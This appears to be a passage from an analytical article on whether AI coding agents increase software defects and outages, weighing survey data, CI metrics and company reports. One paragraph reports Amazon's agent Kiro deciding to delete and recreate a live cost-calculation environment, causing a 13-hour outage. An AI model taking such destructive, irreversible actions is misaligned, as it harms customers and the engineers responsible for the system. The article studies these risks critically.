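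A May 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI concerns productivity rather than defects. According to the summary in DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), productivity dips in the first one to three months and then climbs. The Cursor study found nearly the reverse, with a burst of extra code in the first two months that then faded. Companies may spend those early months on training and new procedures, while an open-source developer can start using a tool right away.

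### What open-source maintainers report

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, worked with partners including the software company Red Hat to ask contributors and maintainers similar questions for its report *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. The survey was open to people whether or not they used AI. It ran from April to June 2026 and drew 234 respondents, according to a Russian news article on the results, *Нейросети ускорили написание кода на 52%. Но у громкой цифры есть подвох* (Antipov, 2026).

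Respondents estimated that AI had cut the time they spent writing code for a typical task from 4 hours 18 minutes to 2 hours 6 minutes, and that review and feedback had become 44% faster. But 59% of maintainers, and 69% of those in large projects, said they were receiving more pull requests, and 64% of respondents from large teams said that changes made with AI took longer to review. The results on review may differ because they describe different jobs. A contributor can get quick comments from an AI reviewer, while a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept a stranger's code.

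Respondents estimated that about 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated, and 31% in large projects. Only 111 people gave an estimate, and nobody checked the pull requests. These figures aren't defect rates, because they would include a careful fix written by an agent as well as a careless one written by a person.

The answers about habits bear more directly on defects. In the survey, 61% of contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully, so nearly four in ten do less. The survey also found that 19% never disclose that they used AI, so studies that rely on labels will count some of their changes as human. Contributors may also exaggerate how carefully they check, so maintainers may receive more unread code than these figures indicate.

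### Figures on activity

Companies count pull requests and test runs automatically, so most of their published figures describe activity. CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code changes automatically, analysed more than 28 million automated runs, and daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises the results. Average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase came from the busiest 5% of teams. The median team's activity on feature branches, where developers work before merging, grew by only 15%. A defect forecast based on the average would therefore be far too high for most teams and too low for a few.

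The summary also states that AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix. If "breaks" means that an automated run fails, the figure describes defects that tests caught, often before the code reached the main branch. An agent may deliberately submit unfinished code to see which tests fail and then fix it, which would raise the failure rate even if the final code were sound. Incidents per merged change would show whether users are worse off. CircleCI benefits if customers believe that AI code needs more testing, just as CodeRabbit benefits from its count of issues per pull request.

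At Uber, engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month produce 52% more pull requests than their colleagues, according to *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026). If their pull requests are as reliable as anyone else's, any extra defects would come only from the higher volume. If these engineers were already the company's most productive, some of the 52% difference predates their use of agents. Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, points out that Uber's account of its gains did not mention quality.

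Measuring AI use can change the volume of code. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that managers there now consider each engineer's AI use in performance reviews. Light use counts against people whose results already look weak, and heavy use counts in favour of strong performers. This gives engineers a reason to use agents even where an agent adds nothing. If a company also rewards the number of pull requests, engineers have a reason to split their work or submit changes that nobody needs.

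Spotify's merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, the company changed how it tests and monitors its software and reviewed its capacity to roll back to an earlier version after a failure.

Responses like Spotify's make company data harder to interpret. If a company doubles its code changes, improves its tests and then reports a steady number of incidents, the extra changes may have been harmless, or the better tests may have offset the harm. To find out which, the company would have to introduce the better tests in some teams before others.

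### Outages and visible bugs

In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's online retail business had called its engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Orosz quotes the newspaper's account of the briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note added that the company had not yet fully established good practices and safeguards for some new uses of AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer's approval for changes they made with AI.

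The newspaper also linked at least two incidents at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, to AI coding tools. In December 2025, engineers allowed Amazon's agent, Kiro, to change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Orosz argues that the engineers who gave the agent such broad permissions are responsible, though people are still learning what agents might do with such permissions.

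Unlike the defects in the repository studies, the damage in the Kiro outage seems to have come from an agent acting on a running system, not from a faulty line of code that somebody later repaired. SZZ and static analysis examine only code, so both could miss an incident like this. One action with the wrong permissions was enough to cause the outage, so limiting what an agent can delete would do more to prevent a repeat than slowing the rate of commits.

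Anthropic comes closer to the extreme case of a company whose software is almost wholly the work of agents. Claude Code generates about 80% of its code, according to Orosz, who describes a fault on the Claude website that affected paying customers each time they visited:

1. The page displayed the text box before it had finished loading.
2. The customer began to type.
3. About a second later, the customer's subscription details arrived.
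4. The page reset the box and deleted what the customer had typed.

Anthropic fixed the fault within three days of Orosz's public complaint. A test that typed into the box while the page was loading would have caught it, which suggests a gap in checking. Orosz infers from the company's heavy use of agents that one probably wrote the code, but this isn't certain. Orosz also thinks that releasing products quickly and fixing flaws later may make business sense for Anthropic. The company built Claude Cowork, an assistant for office documents, in ten days, and could fix its flaws while competitors were still catching up.

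Single cases like these can show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens, because changes that work rarely get reported. The number of outages involving AI also means little without knowing what share of all changes involve AI. Suppose that four of a company's ten worst outages in a quarter came from AI-assisted changes. If AI-assisted changes made up 10% of all changes, they were six times as likely as the others to cause a bad outage. If they made up 60%, they were less than half as likely. At a company where agents write 80% of the code, most outages would involve agents' code even if it were somewhat safer than people's.

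A fall in incidents after Amazon introduced its approval rule would be weak evidence that closer checking helps, because the company introduced the rule after an unusually bad run of outages, and such runs tend to end by themselves. It would be more informative to apply the rule first to a randomly chosen half of the teams, then compare incidents per deployment and the hours senior engineers spent on approvals in both halves.
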